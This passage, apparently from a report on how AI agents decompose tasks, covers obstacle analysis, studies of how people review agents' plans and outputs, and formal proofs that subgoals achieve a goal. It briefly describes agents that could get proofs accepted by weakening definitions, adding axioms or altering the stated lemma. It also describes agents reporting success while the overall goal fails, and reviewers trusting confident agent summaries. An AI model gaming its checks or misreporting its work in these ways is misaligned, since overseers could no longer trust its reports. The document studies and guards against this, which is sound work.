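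When the tool analysed its own design, a stronger pair of models recovered 18 of 21 expected principles for sound analysis and all 8 for governing the tool. A weaker pair recovered 12 and 3, respectively. The researchers had written the expected principles themselves, and a program counted one as recovered if the text had matching words, so the scores measure what the models mentioned, not how well they understood it. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, which is a lot for an engineer to review. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that unguarded tools of this kind cite safety standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test.

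None of these studies measures how many obstacles a model misses in a given plan. But they suggest that a model can go through a fixed checklist for every subgoal, though it shouldn't decide alone which obstacles are safe to ignore.

### Facts that nobody knows

No technique for generating obstacles can use a fact that nobody has put into Dom. If the aircraft's designers hadn't known that aquaplaning can stop the wheels from turning, working back from the goal would have produced O1 and O2 but not O3. In the migration, the missing fact might be that the old database cuts off long notes.

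Engineers can also learn the missing facts from failures after they happen. *From Failure to Alignment* suggests deriving obstacles from records of successful and failed runs. In its example of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, a detection failure is narrowed down to a specific obstacle, that the pedestrian is too small to detect, and the engineers can respond by training the system on more images of children. This helps the next car, but the method is no use for an action that an agent takes once and can't undo.

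The completeness check offers some protection in advance because it shows what the engineer doesn't know. An engineer who can't justify D4 knows that the wheels might fail to turn for an unknown reason, and can look for a response that works whatever the reason is. In the London study, van Lamsweerde and Letier could plan for the ambulance tracking system reporting a wrong position without knowing why it might do so. Comparing customer numbers before the switch likewise reveals a missing record, whether the loss was caused by a rejected address, a crash or something unforeseen. It would not reveal the shortened notes, because the customer numbers would all match even if the notes broke off in mid-sentence.

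## Which errors do people notice, and which do they miss?

A person is often the last check on an agent's work. In the database migration, the manager might read the plan on Monday, check the work during the week, and inspect the result before anyone wipes the old database. How much these reviews protect the company depends on which errors a reviewer tends to notice. The spacecraft testers seem to have caught wrong requirements more reliably than missing ones. If reviewers of agents' work are similar, they will tend to overlook what a plan leaves out.

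### How well do people inspect requirements?

Software teams have long inspected requirements documents by having several reviewers read them separately, then meet to combine the faults they found. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three ways of reading, with 48 graduate students as reviewers. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta) then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

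All the reviewers received a list of fault types. Some were omissions, where the document leaves out important information, and the others were commissions, where it contains something incorrect, redundant or ambiguous. What else they received depended on the method:

- Ad hoc readers got no further help.
- Checklist readers all got the same list of detailed questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
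- Scenario readers each got a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

Reviewers worked in teams of three and had two hours to read each document. One document described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and had 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26. The faults were either already in the original documents or made by accident when the researchers adapted them.

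| Average share of known faults a team found | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenario readers did best in all four rows, even though their procedures covered only about half the faults the checklist did. Porter and Votta argue that a checklist gives readers things to worry about but no method for checking them. A reader asked whether all interfaces are clearly defined can glance at the interface section, think it looks clear, and move on.

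Student reviewers did about as well with checklists as with ad hoc reading, but professionals did worse with checklists. The professionals also found a smaller share of the faults than the students in every combination of method and document. The students were taking a course in formal methods, and most of each document was in a formal notation, which helps explain the gap. Each of the professionals' averages comes from only two teams, so the size of any difference between those averages is uncertain.

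The meetings didn't help either group. In theirs, the professionals found another 5.0% of the known faults but failed to record 6.7% that one of them had already found. For students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Some reviewers may have forgotten faults they had seen, and colleagues may have talked others out of reporting them.

Porter and Votta's results don't show whether readers miss omissions more often than wrong statements, because they give detection rates by method and document but not by type of fault. The totals of 42 and 26 faults also include only those the researchers found when they searched the documents, so they leave out any omission that nobody thought of. This would make any detection rate for omissions too high.

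One way to find out which faults people miss is to plant them. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, put a known number of faults of specific types into a document and gave it to nine inspection teams. Someone who deletes a requirement knows exactly what is missing. But somebody had already thought of that requirement, so its absence may be easier to notice than a gap that was there from the start.

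### Do people recognise a flawed plan?

An agent's plan is much shorter than a requirements document, and the person reading it usually wrote the request. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online worked through six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action.

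One group of participants could edit the plan, a second could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Three of the six plans were flawed.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | People who distrusted it | Correct results with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | Both transactions are in one step, so the agent performs only one | 16% | 0% |
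| Repay a credit card | No step looks up the full card number | 16% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | The last step matches none of the agent's possible actions | 6% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | None | 5% | 95% |
| Book two flights | None | 14% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 19% | 6% |

The third column covers the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, since they all judged the same ones. Across all tasks, they distrusted flawed and correct plans equally often, 13% of the time, so their trust did not indicate which plans were flawed.

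Some of that trust was reasonable, because the credit card plan usually worked despite its missing step. The currency plan never worked, but its flaw was hard to see because it correctly described both transactions in the request. To notice the problem, a participant had to remember from the tutorial that the agent performs one action per step, which is a domain property in the terms of the completeness condition.

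Letting people edit the plans improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans worse. On the 1-to-5 scale used by He et al., editing raised the currency plan's average score from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and its share of correct results rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. The credit card plan, which needed an extra step, stayed at about 3. The correct plans fell from 5.0 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. When nobody corrected the agent's actions, edited alarm plans gave the right result in 75% of cases, compared with 95% for the originals.

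Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. This is consistent with people finding it easier to reject steps in a plan than to supply missing ones, though the repair plan contained a surplus step that they had good reason to delete. One participant explained leaving most of the plans alone by saying that "they looked fine". The editing tools may explain some of the damage done by edits, since participants asked for an undo button. The model was also weak by current standards, and a stronger one might have handled a clumsily edited plan.

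In the Japan task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving each action gave people a chance to stop this and raised the share of correct results from 3–6% to 22–23%, but most people still ended up with the wrong trip. They had the written request to compare the itinerary with, but it listed two travel times, seven things to see or do, a fixed date for one of them and a limit on hotel prices, and checking an itinerary against all of that is tedious.

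### Which of the agent's assumptions do people see?

An agent also makes choices while it works that aren't in any plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review such choices in Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows a log of its actions with screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

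In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer.

The most common error, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the price of a child's ticket when it couldn't find it. Three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

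That assumption seems to have come from the design of the website. Visitors to the aquarium have to tick a box to get the residents' price, and the agent consistently left it unticked. On the Seattle Children's Museum site, which shows all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. Nobody reading the final figure for the aquarium would have had reason to think about the unticked box.

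Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices change from day to day. They wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. Finding the assumption about prices showed them that their own request was incomplete and had no single right answer.

People also noticed some problems and chose not to correct them. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes it should have listed, but thought five was probably good enough. Another saw that the agent was using an unofficial website for the aquarium prices and decided to trust it anyway. Only the first decision looks sensible, but both would count as errors left uncorrected after review.

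The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited answer linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked the ones that were met, and stated the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited answer and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of this difference. Participants also took longest to review the specification, averaging almost nine minutes compared with six and a half for the others.

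People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it can show that the agent took a reasonable step, such as searching a staff directory, without showing that it read the wrong entry.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an improved version of the specification into the agent's log. This version marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked every item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. Hedges' g, in the last column, is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

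| | Ordinary log | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The study is too small to establish any of these effects firmly. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and time both include zero, and the interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

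The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from finding more errors. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary log and the same number with the new display, but they also rejected two correct answers with the ordinary log and none with the new display. So the new display may have helped people find the same number of errors faster, and it made them more comfortable with the errors they missed.

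A likely reason is that the researchers wrote the display by hand from the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick, which repeated the agent's mistake in a more convincing form. Participants also tended to check what they could settle easily, such as arithmetic, and missed errors in other parts of the task.

The list of assumptions is harder to judge. Participants in the second study praised it, and two used it to find errors. Participants in the third study thought it would be more useful in everyday work, where the user would know, for example, whether the family lives in Washington. The researchers had chosen questions with fixed answers, so participants could apply little personal knowledge.

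### What do people check when the tests pass?

Software developers can run code as well as read it, so they have better ways to find errors than someone reading a log. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded how 36 people who knew Python used these methods. Each participant had a coding agent write six short functions. Two were correct, two had a blatant defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants were warned at the start that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could reopen the full list of requirements at any time.

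Participants readily found the blatant defects, partly because of how the study was designed. A comment beside the failed checks explained the problem, and nobody could move on until the checks passed. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their certainty that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few participants simply accepted the code. The researchers went through the recordings to find out how far each review got.

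| How far the review of a silent defect got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it successfully | 4 |
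| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the function had to add up each customer's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A participant had to suspect that the code might mishandle refunds before they would think of that test.

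How often people fixed a defect depended heavily on which one it was.

| Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|
| A customer's total ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Tags that differ only in capital letters end up separate | 6 of 12 |
| A waiting list uses the request that comes first in the file, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| A machine's status comes from the first reading in the file, not the latest one | 4 of 12 |
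| A person who attends two classes appears in only one of them | 3 of 12 |
| Two classes are merged when one starts at the moment the other ends | 1 of 12 |

Average confidence hardly varied between these tasks, and it was 4.1 out of 5 even in the last one, where 11 of 12 people missed the defect. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught a silent defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Asking reviewers what they checked may therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are.

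Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This makes sense if finding a defect depends on knowing how the work can go wrong, which people don't learn by delegating it.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three functions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but their checks more often tested the right thing and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there was no control group without the feedback.

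A blatant defect may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a blatant one, and 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because the second figure comes from six people. If the effect is real, reviewers will tend to be inattentive when an agent that is usually right makes a mistake.

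### Noticed and missed errors by type

None of these studies was designed to compare all the ways a plan can go wrong, so the evidence for some types of error is indirect.

| Error | How often people notice it | Closest evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Usually | Programmers readily found defects that made checks fail (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Moderate. The study required them to get the checks to pass. |
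| Wrong statement or result | About half the time or less | People rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Moderate. Both are direct tests, but of finished work and not of plans. |
| Contradiction | Unknown | Some inspectors searched for inconsistencies, but there is no separate detection rate (Porter and Votta) | No direct test |
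| Missing subgoal | Seldom | 16% distrusted a plan without a necessary lookup, and editing didn't improve it (He and colleagues) | Weak. It is one task, and the plan often worked anyway. |
| False domain assumption | Seldom | 2 of 12 noticed that the agent assumed they lived out of state (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Weak. It is one task with 12 people. |
| Lost constraint | Probably seldom (inference) | Most people who approved each action still got a trip that didn't match their request (He and colleagues) | Weak. The agent broke the constraint while acting, and no handoff had removed it. |
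| Plausible stand-in | Perhaps half the time | 3 of 6 noticed that a ticket price was an estimate (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Very weak. There are only six cases. |

The figures in different rows come from different people, tasks and measures, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. The evidence supports only one large difference, between failures that are obvious without checking and all other errors.

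A lost constraint may be even harder to notice than the Japan trip suggests, because those participants could see their complete request. If a handoff turns the import check into a formality, a manager who reads only the brief for wiping the old database has to remember that the check was originally a condition.

### Does an omission leave nothing to compare?

Readers may miss omissions because they have nothing to compare them with, an explanation that fits the aquarium example well. The final figure looked like any other price, and nothing on the page showed that it depended on the user living outside Washington. One participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained about agents' citations for a similar reason: "We can only validate by the path they go through". Other participants wanted to see what the agent had looked for and not found, and which sources it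 had never opened.

But the rest of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation as well. The surplus step in the television repair plan was visible, yet people distrusted that plan less than either of the other flawed ones. The silent defect that people missed most often was also visible, as a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been "less than", and they had the requirements to compare it with. The defect they fixed most often was close to an omission, since the code never subtracted refunds.

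Whether readers notice an error seems to depend more on whether they have an expectation that it violates. Everyone knows that a refund should reduce a bill, so a missing one is easy to notice, but few people have a firm view on what a program should do when one class ends at ten o'clock and the next begins at the same time. This explanation comes from the results of six small tasks, and nobody has tested it on new ones. It would explain why experienced programmers have an advantage, since they bring more expectations to the code. It also implies that omissions are hard to see mainly because readers seldom have a specific expectation about something that nobody has mentioned.

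It also suggests why some review aids worked better than others. One scenario procedure used by Porter and colleagues has the reader identify at least one function that uses each of the system's outputs. A reader who can't name one has found a possible omission. The display of requirements and assumptions, by contrast, gave people the agent's answers along with the questions, so they could agree without forming an expectation of their own. Nobody has compared the two aids on the same task, but a display that left the answers blank might do better.

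The manager in the migration could borrow the idea from the scenarios to check the plan "export, convert, import, switch over", which looks complete when read from top to bottom. The manager could imagine one customer who changes their address on Thursday and logs in on Saturday, and try to name the subtask that makes each of these work. No subtask covers the changed address, and none moves the login details. The exercise takes a few minutes and needs no technical knowledge, but it finds only the gaps that affect the imagined customer. The manager would have to imagine a customer with unusually long notes to find out that the old database cuts them off.

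## How can one prove that the subgoals achieve the goal?

Imagining one customer can reveal a gap in a plan, but only a proof can show that no gaps remain. Letier and van Lamsweerde explain that in KAOS, every decomposition of a formal goal creates a proof obligation, meaning that someone must show that the subgoals and the facts of the domain entail the goal. For the mine pump, this means deriving "the pump is on when the water is too high" from the three statements about the sensor, the controller and the motor. At the bottom of the tree, engineers turn a subgoal into rules for switching the pump on and off, and someone must also prove that those rules entail the subgoal.

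One way to meet an obligation is to use a theorem prover, a program that helps its user construct and check formal arguments. Van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, calls this a heavyweight approach because it needs an expert. It also gives little help when the proof fails, since a subgoal may be missing or the expert may just not have found the right argument yet.

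### Patterns that someone has already proved

*Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) describes a method that takes less work. Many decompositions have the same form, so a specialist can prove that form correct once and add it to a catalogue. Other engineers can then fill in their own conditions and reuse the proof.

The patterns use temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. P ⇒ ◊Q means that whenever P holds, Q holds then or at some later time. P W Q means that P keeps holding unless Q occurs, so if Q never occurs, P holds forever. Two common patterns for achieving P ⇒ ◊Q are:

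| Pattern | Subgoals | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | P ⇒ ◊R | P always leads to a halfway point, R. |
| | R ⇒ ◊Q | R always leads to Q. |
| Case | P ∧ R ⇒ ◊Q | When P and R hold together, Q follows. |
| | P ⇒ ◊R | Whenever P holds, R holds then or later. |
| | P ⇒ P W Q | Once P holds, it lasts unless Q occurs. |

The milestone pattern is easy to believe. Van Lamsweerde's proof of the case pattern takes 11 lines of logic, but the idea is simple. Suppose P holds now and Q never occurs. The third subgoal then implies that P holds forever. The second implies that R holds at some point, and P still holds then. The first implies that Q follows, which contradicts the assumption that Q never occurs, so Q must occur.

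Van Lamsweerde uses the case pattern to find a missing subgoal in a train system. The track consists of blocks, and the goal is that a train on one block eventually reaches the next. Two subgoals are easy to think of: the next block's signal eventually shows "go", and a train with a "go" signal eventually moves on. They match two parts of the case pattern, where P is "the train is on this block", R is "the signal shows go" and Q is "the train is on the next block". The third part, which neither subgoal matches, requires the train to wait on its block until it reaches the next one. Without this requirement, the signal might show "go" only after the train has left in the other direction.

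An engineer can also start with an incomplete decomposition and look up every pattern in the catalogue that fits it. In one of van Lamsweerde's examples, the engineer finds three subgoals that would each complete the decomposition, and chooses among them by cost, safety or other soft goals. A plan that fits none of the catalogue's patterns may still be good, but someone has to prove it another way.

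### Six hours of new customers

The database migration looks like a chain of milestones. A record is in the old database, then in the export file, then in the new database. Written as exact statements about a record r, with conversion counted as part of the import, the plan is:

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Every record in the old database at the switch is in the new one | Old(r, switch) → New(r, switch) |
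| Subgoal 1 | Every record in the old database at the export is in the file | Old(r, export) → File(r) |
| Subgoal 2 | Every record in the file is in the new database by the switch | File(r) → New(r, switch) |

Together, the subgoals guarantee that every record in the old database *at the export* reaches the new one, but the goal covers the records there *at the switch*. If someone opens an account between the export and the switch, their record is in the old database at the switch but was never in the file. Neither subgoal applies to that record, so both can hold while the goal fails.

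Suppose the old database holds 10,000 records when it is exported, customers create 40 new ones an hour, nobody deletes any, and the switch comes six hours later. The export subagent exports all 10,000 records and the import subagent imports all 10,000, so both truthfully report success. But the old database now holds 10,240 records, and 240 customers have lost their accounts. Comparing the customer numbers in the exported file with those in the new database checks the import but won't reveal the missing accounts, because the two lists match. To find them, the orchestrator has to compare the two databases.

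The proof is missing the premise that every record in the old database at the switch was already there at the export. The company can make this true by freezing all changes to the old database for those six hours. With the freeze, any record in the old database at the switch was also there at the export, so it is in the file and therefore in the new database.

But the manager also wanted customers to keep using their accounts throughout, and a freeze stops them from changing an address or opening an account. In his survey, van Lamsweerde calls such goals divergent. Goals diverge if they can't all hold in some possible circumstance, called a boundary condition, but dropping any one of them would remove the contradiction. Here the boundary condition is that a customer tries to save something during the freeze, which is practically certain in six hours at 40 new records an hour. A shorter freeze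 makes the conflict less likely but doesn't rule it out. If new records arrive at random, even a 30-second freeze has a 28% chance of turning a new customer away.

A better repair is for the website to save every change in both databases, starting just before the export. This adds a third subgoal:

- Subgoal 3: every record that enters the old database after the export is also in the new one by the switch.

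Every record in the old database at the time of the switch was either there at the export or added later. The first two subgoals cover the 10,000 older records and the third covers the 240 newer ones, so all 10,240 reach the new database and nobody has to stop using their account.

The order matters because about seven new records are lost if double saving starts ten minutes after the export. The repair also introduces obstacles that need another round of analysis. The import could replace a customer's new address with the older one in the file, and if the website requires every save to reach both databases, customers can't save anything while the new one is down.

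### Letting a program find the counterexample

A solver can find the lost record without anyone having to imagine it. The engineer gives it the subgoals, the domain properties and the opposite of the goal, and asks whether they can all be true together:

G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

If they can, the solution is a counterexample to the decomposition.

Van Lamsweerde describes a tool called FAUST that does this for KAOS goals. The user picks a few objects, such as one train and three blocks, and sets a maximum length for the sequence of events. FAUST turns the question into a formula whose variables are all true or false and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. FAUST then translates the answer back into a sequence of events. Given only the two obvious subgoals for the train, it produced a sequence in which the train goes back to the previous block,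 which points to the missing subgoal.

The migration is small enough to check by hand. Each record has four true-or-false facts, which give 16 combinations: whether it is in the old database at the export, in the file, in the old database at the switch, and in the new database at the switch.

1. The goal must fail, so the record is in the old database at the switch and not in the new one.
2. By subgoal 2, the record can't have been in the file, or it would be in the new database.
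3. By subgoal 1, it can't have been in the old database at the export, or it would be in the file.

The only remaining combination describes a record created after the export. Adding either the freeze or subgoal 3 rules it out, so the solver finds no counterexample.

Van Lamsweerde warns that a search like this can find faults in a decomposition but cannot prove that there are none, because it covers only a limited number of objects and steps. One record is enough here because each statement concerns a single record. But if the new database rejected customers whose email address was already in use, it would take two records to produce the failure, and a search with one record would miss it.

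A model checker takes a description of how the system behaves and explores every state the system can reach. If a state violates the goal, the checker reports the steps that led there. For example, a developer could describe an import subagent that may stop at any record and check whether the orchestrator would still switch over. Such descriptions are hard to build, as van Lamsweerde notes of the state machines used in KAOS. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of subagents. Ten subagents with ten states each can be in up to ten billion combinations.

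### Contracts between subtasks

Engineers who build a system from separate parts sometimes write an assume-guarantee contract for each part. The contract states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. To prove that the system works, they must show that each assumption holds and that the guarantees together entail the goal.

| Subtask | Assumes | Guarantees |
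|---|---|---|
| Export | The old database is readable | The file contains every record in the old database at the export |
| Import | The file contains every record in the old database at the switch | Every record in the old database at the switch is in the new one |

The import subagent guarantees exactly the goal, but it assumes a file with 10,240 records, and the export guarantees one with only 10,000. Comparing the two contracts reveals the same gap the solver found and also shows that it lies between the export and import subtasks.

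Contracts would suit teams of agents because a subtask brief can contain one. If the orchestrator replaces a subagent but keeps the same contract, it needs to check only the new subagent's work, not the whole argument. However, someone has to write down every assumption, including the ones that seem too obvious to mention.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the export subagent promises to finish the file once the import subagent has opened it, and the import subagent promises to open the file once it is finished. Both keep their promises if neither ever starts. To avoid this, an engineer has to order the promises so that each depends only on earlier ones.

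### Checking hierarchical plans

In hierarchical planning, a branch of AI, a planner divides tasks by following methods from a library. The method for "migrate" might be "export, import, switch over". A program can test whether the library's methods allow a finished plan, and it can step through the actions to check that each is possible when its turn comes. The first test is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

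Neither test shows that a method achieves what a person wanted. Whoever wrote the library is responsible for that. An orchestrator that decides for itself how to divide a request has no such library, so this kind of checker can confirm that the subtasks fit together but not that they are the right ones.

Stepping through the actions could also miss the 240 customers, because classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless an action in the plan changes it. The plan doesn't include customers' actions, so in the simulation nobody opens an account for six hours. In KAOS, by van Lamsweerde's account, anything may happen unless the specification forbids it. This makes specifications longer, because engineers have to rule out unwanted changes one by one, but the plan can't be proved correct if it overlooks customers who could open accounts during those six hours.

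### A proof assistant that checks the decomposition

Some AI systems already check their own decompositions this way, mostly in mathematics. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents one for real-time scheduling, where engineers need to prove that a computer in a car or an aircraft will always finish its tasks on time. The proofs are written in Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

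A primary agent divides a lemma (a statement to be proved) into subgoals. Before any subagent starts work, the primary agent writes a skeleton of the whole proof, using the command "admit" in place of each subgoal's proof so that Rocq accepts the subgoal for now without one. If Rocq accepts the skeleton, the subgoals entail the lemma.

One example is the lemma a + c ≤ b + d. The agent splits it into a ≤ b and c ≤ d, then splits a ≤ b into a ≤ e and e ≤ b. Before anyone knows whether these inequalities are true, Rocq confirms that they are enough to prove the lemma.

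The skeleton therefore shows whether the subgoals are complete, but not whether they are consistent. If an agent chose the subgoal 0 = 1, Rocq would accept the skeleton, since anything follows from a contradiction. In mathematics this only wastes time, because no subagent can prove that 0 = 1. In the migration, however, a subagent with an impossible subgoal might report that it had finished.

When a subagent fails, it reports what was missing, and the primary agent writes a new decomposition but keeps the subgoals that other subagents have proved. The agent was fairly good at outlining a proof but often left the subgoals too large, so Liu, Ren and colleagues added guidelines from their own experience. They also tried to have a language model derive such guidelines from records of earlier attempts, with poor results. They suspect that the model couldn't connect a late failure to the decomposition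 that caused it. This fits models' poor performance at locating where errors originate in agents' runs.

With GPT-5.4, ProsaBuddy proved 17 of 24 lemmas from the research literature. A version without decomposition proved 14, and OpenCode, the general coding agent on which the system is built, proved 3. On two of the hardest lemmas that both versions of ProsaBuddy proved, the full system used about twice as many tokens, for example 48.8 million instead of 23.1 million. These comparisons rest on one run per lemma, so a difference of three could partly be luck. The full system also usually had a human-written proof to follow, and without it the system proved only 15 lemmas.

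Liu, Ren and colleagues don't accept a proof just because Rocq does, since an agent can get a proof through by weakening a definition, adding a convenient axiom or altering the lemma. A separate program therefore compares the finished file with a stored copy of the original and rejects any change outside the proof, apart from imports of trusted libraries. An agent's work should likewise be rejected if it changes "every record" to "every active record".

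### What the 21.6% failure rate measures

In *VERIFY-RL*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models produce bad subproblems. They trained small models on calculus problems, moving from easy to hard. An earlier method had a model invent easier versions of each hard problem. They tested such subproblems against three conditions.

| Condition | Subproblems that fail |
|---|---|
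| Easier: the subproblem has fewer nested functions | 5.8% |
| Helpful: its solution appears in the solution of the original | 11.3% |
| Related: a rule of calculus leads from one to the other | 8.7% |
| At least one of the three | 21.6% |

To differentiate sin(cos(x²)), for example, one can first differentiate cos(x²), which is simpler. By the chain rule, its derivative is a factor of the full answer. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues avoid failures by deriving all subproblems from rules of calculus instead of asking a model to propose them.

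The test looks at each subproblem separately, so the 21.6% doesn't measure how many decompositions are incomplete. To differentiate x³ + sin(x²), a model might propose only x³ as a subproblem. This passes all three conditions even though sin(x²) is missing. The studies of goal models that checked one link at a time have the same limitation. The true rate of inadequate decompositions could be higher than 21.6%, and it could be quite different outside calculus.

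The benefit of avoiding these failures is also uncertain. One of the models improved from 57.0% to 79.6% after training, but that compares a trained model with an untrained one. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues estimate that bad subproblems would reduce this gain by about 4.8 points. They multiplied the 21.6% by the total gain rather than training a model on the bad subproblems.

### Thirty thousand theorems

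In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how much the work depended on proof obligations. The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that makes every theorem a separate piece of work and lets a proof use only the statements of the theorems directly below it. Each accepted proof therefore shows that one set of subgoals achieves one goal. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group that helped build the platform, calls Prove2Me projects "structured proof obligations" that people and agents can work on in parallel.

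The final tree has 29,511 theorems and took 11 days to complete. *Prove2Me* (2026) says the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier formalisation by human volunteers, took about eighteen months. The shared tree seems to have mattered a great deal. According to Anthropic, earlier attempts without it failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

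Checking each link was not enough, because an agent can write a subgoal that would be sufficient but is false, and others can then spend days trying to prove it. Agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and a second rejected it after working through a case that the first had only argued about.

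Having an accepted proof for every theorem in the tree was also not enough, because the platform had checked the proofs one at a time. The team recompiled all 29,511 and built them as a single project. They also had to rule out circular proofs, in which two theorems rely on each other, like the two subagents that wait for each other. Finally, an outside tool confirmed that the top theorem was the intended one and that its proof used only the three standard axioms of Lean, the proof assistant.

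The proof took a lot of computation. The agents produced about six billion tokens, and a clean build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. Because agents proved each theorem in isolation, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, it had to change about a quarter of the proof files.

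Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project. In 24 days, dozens of agents directed by the company's staff formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The formalisation has 43.1 million lines. The agents received a blueprint with 108 milestones, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so they didn't have to find the overall decomposition. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also followed a published argument. Both projects are strong evidence that agents can fill in and check a known decomposition on a huge scale, and weaker evidence that they can devise one.

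The classification project also found an error that human readers had missed in a published proof of a key result, the unbalanced group theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the proof dates from 1986 and relied on a claim that fails for a particular group, PSL₂(49). That counterexample invalidated the argument, so the project had to prove the theorem another way. The intermediate steps can therefore be unsound even when the goal is true and the author is respected.

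### What a proof leaves open

A proof can show that the formal goal follows from the formal subgoals, but not that the formal goal is what the manager meant. In the migration, whether "every record in the old database is in the new one" is true depends on what counts as the same record. If records only need to have the same customer number, the original plan with a ban on new accounts satisfies the goal, even if a customer who changed address on Thursday finds the old address on Saturday. If their contents must match too, the same plan fails. The goal also doesn't rule out records that shouldn't be in the new database. A customer who closes an account after the export could find it open again, because the import would restore it from the file.

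The goal also doesn't mention login details, so a solver would not detect that no subtask moves them. Van Lamsweerde defines completeness relative to the goals someone has identified and the domain properties someone knows.

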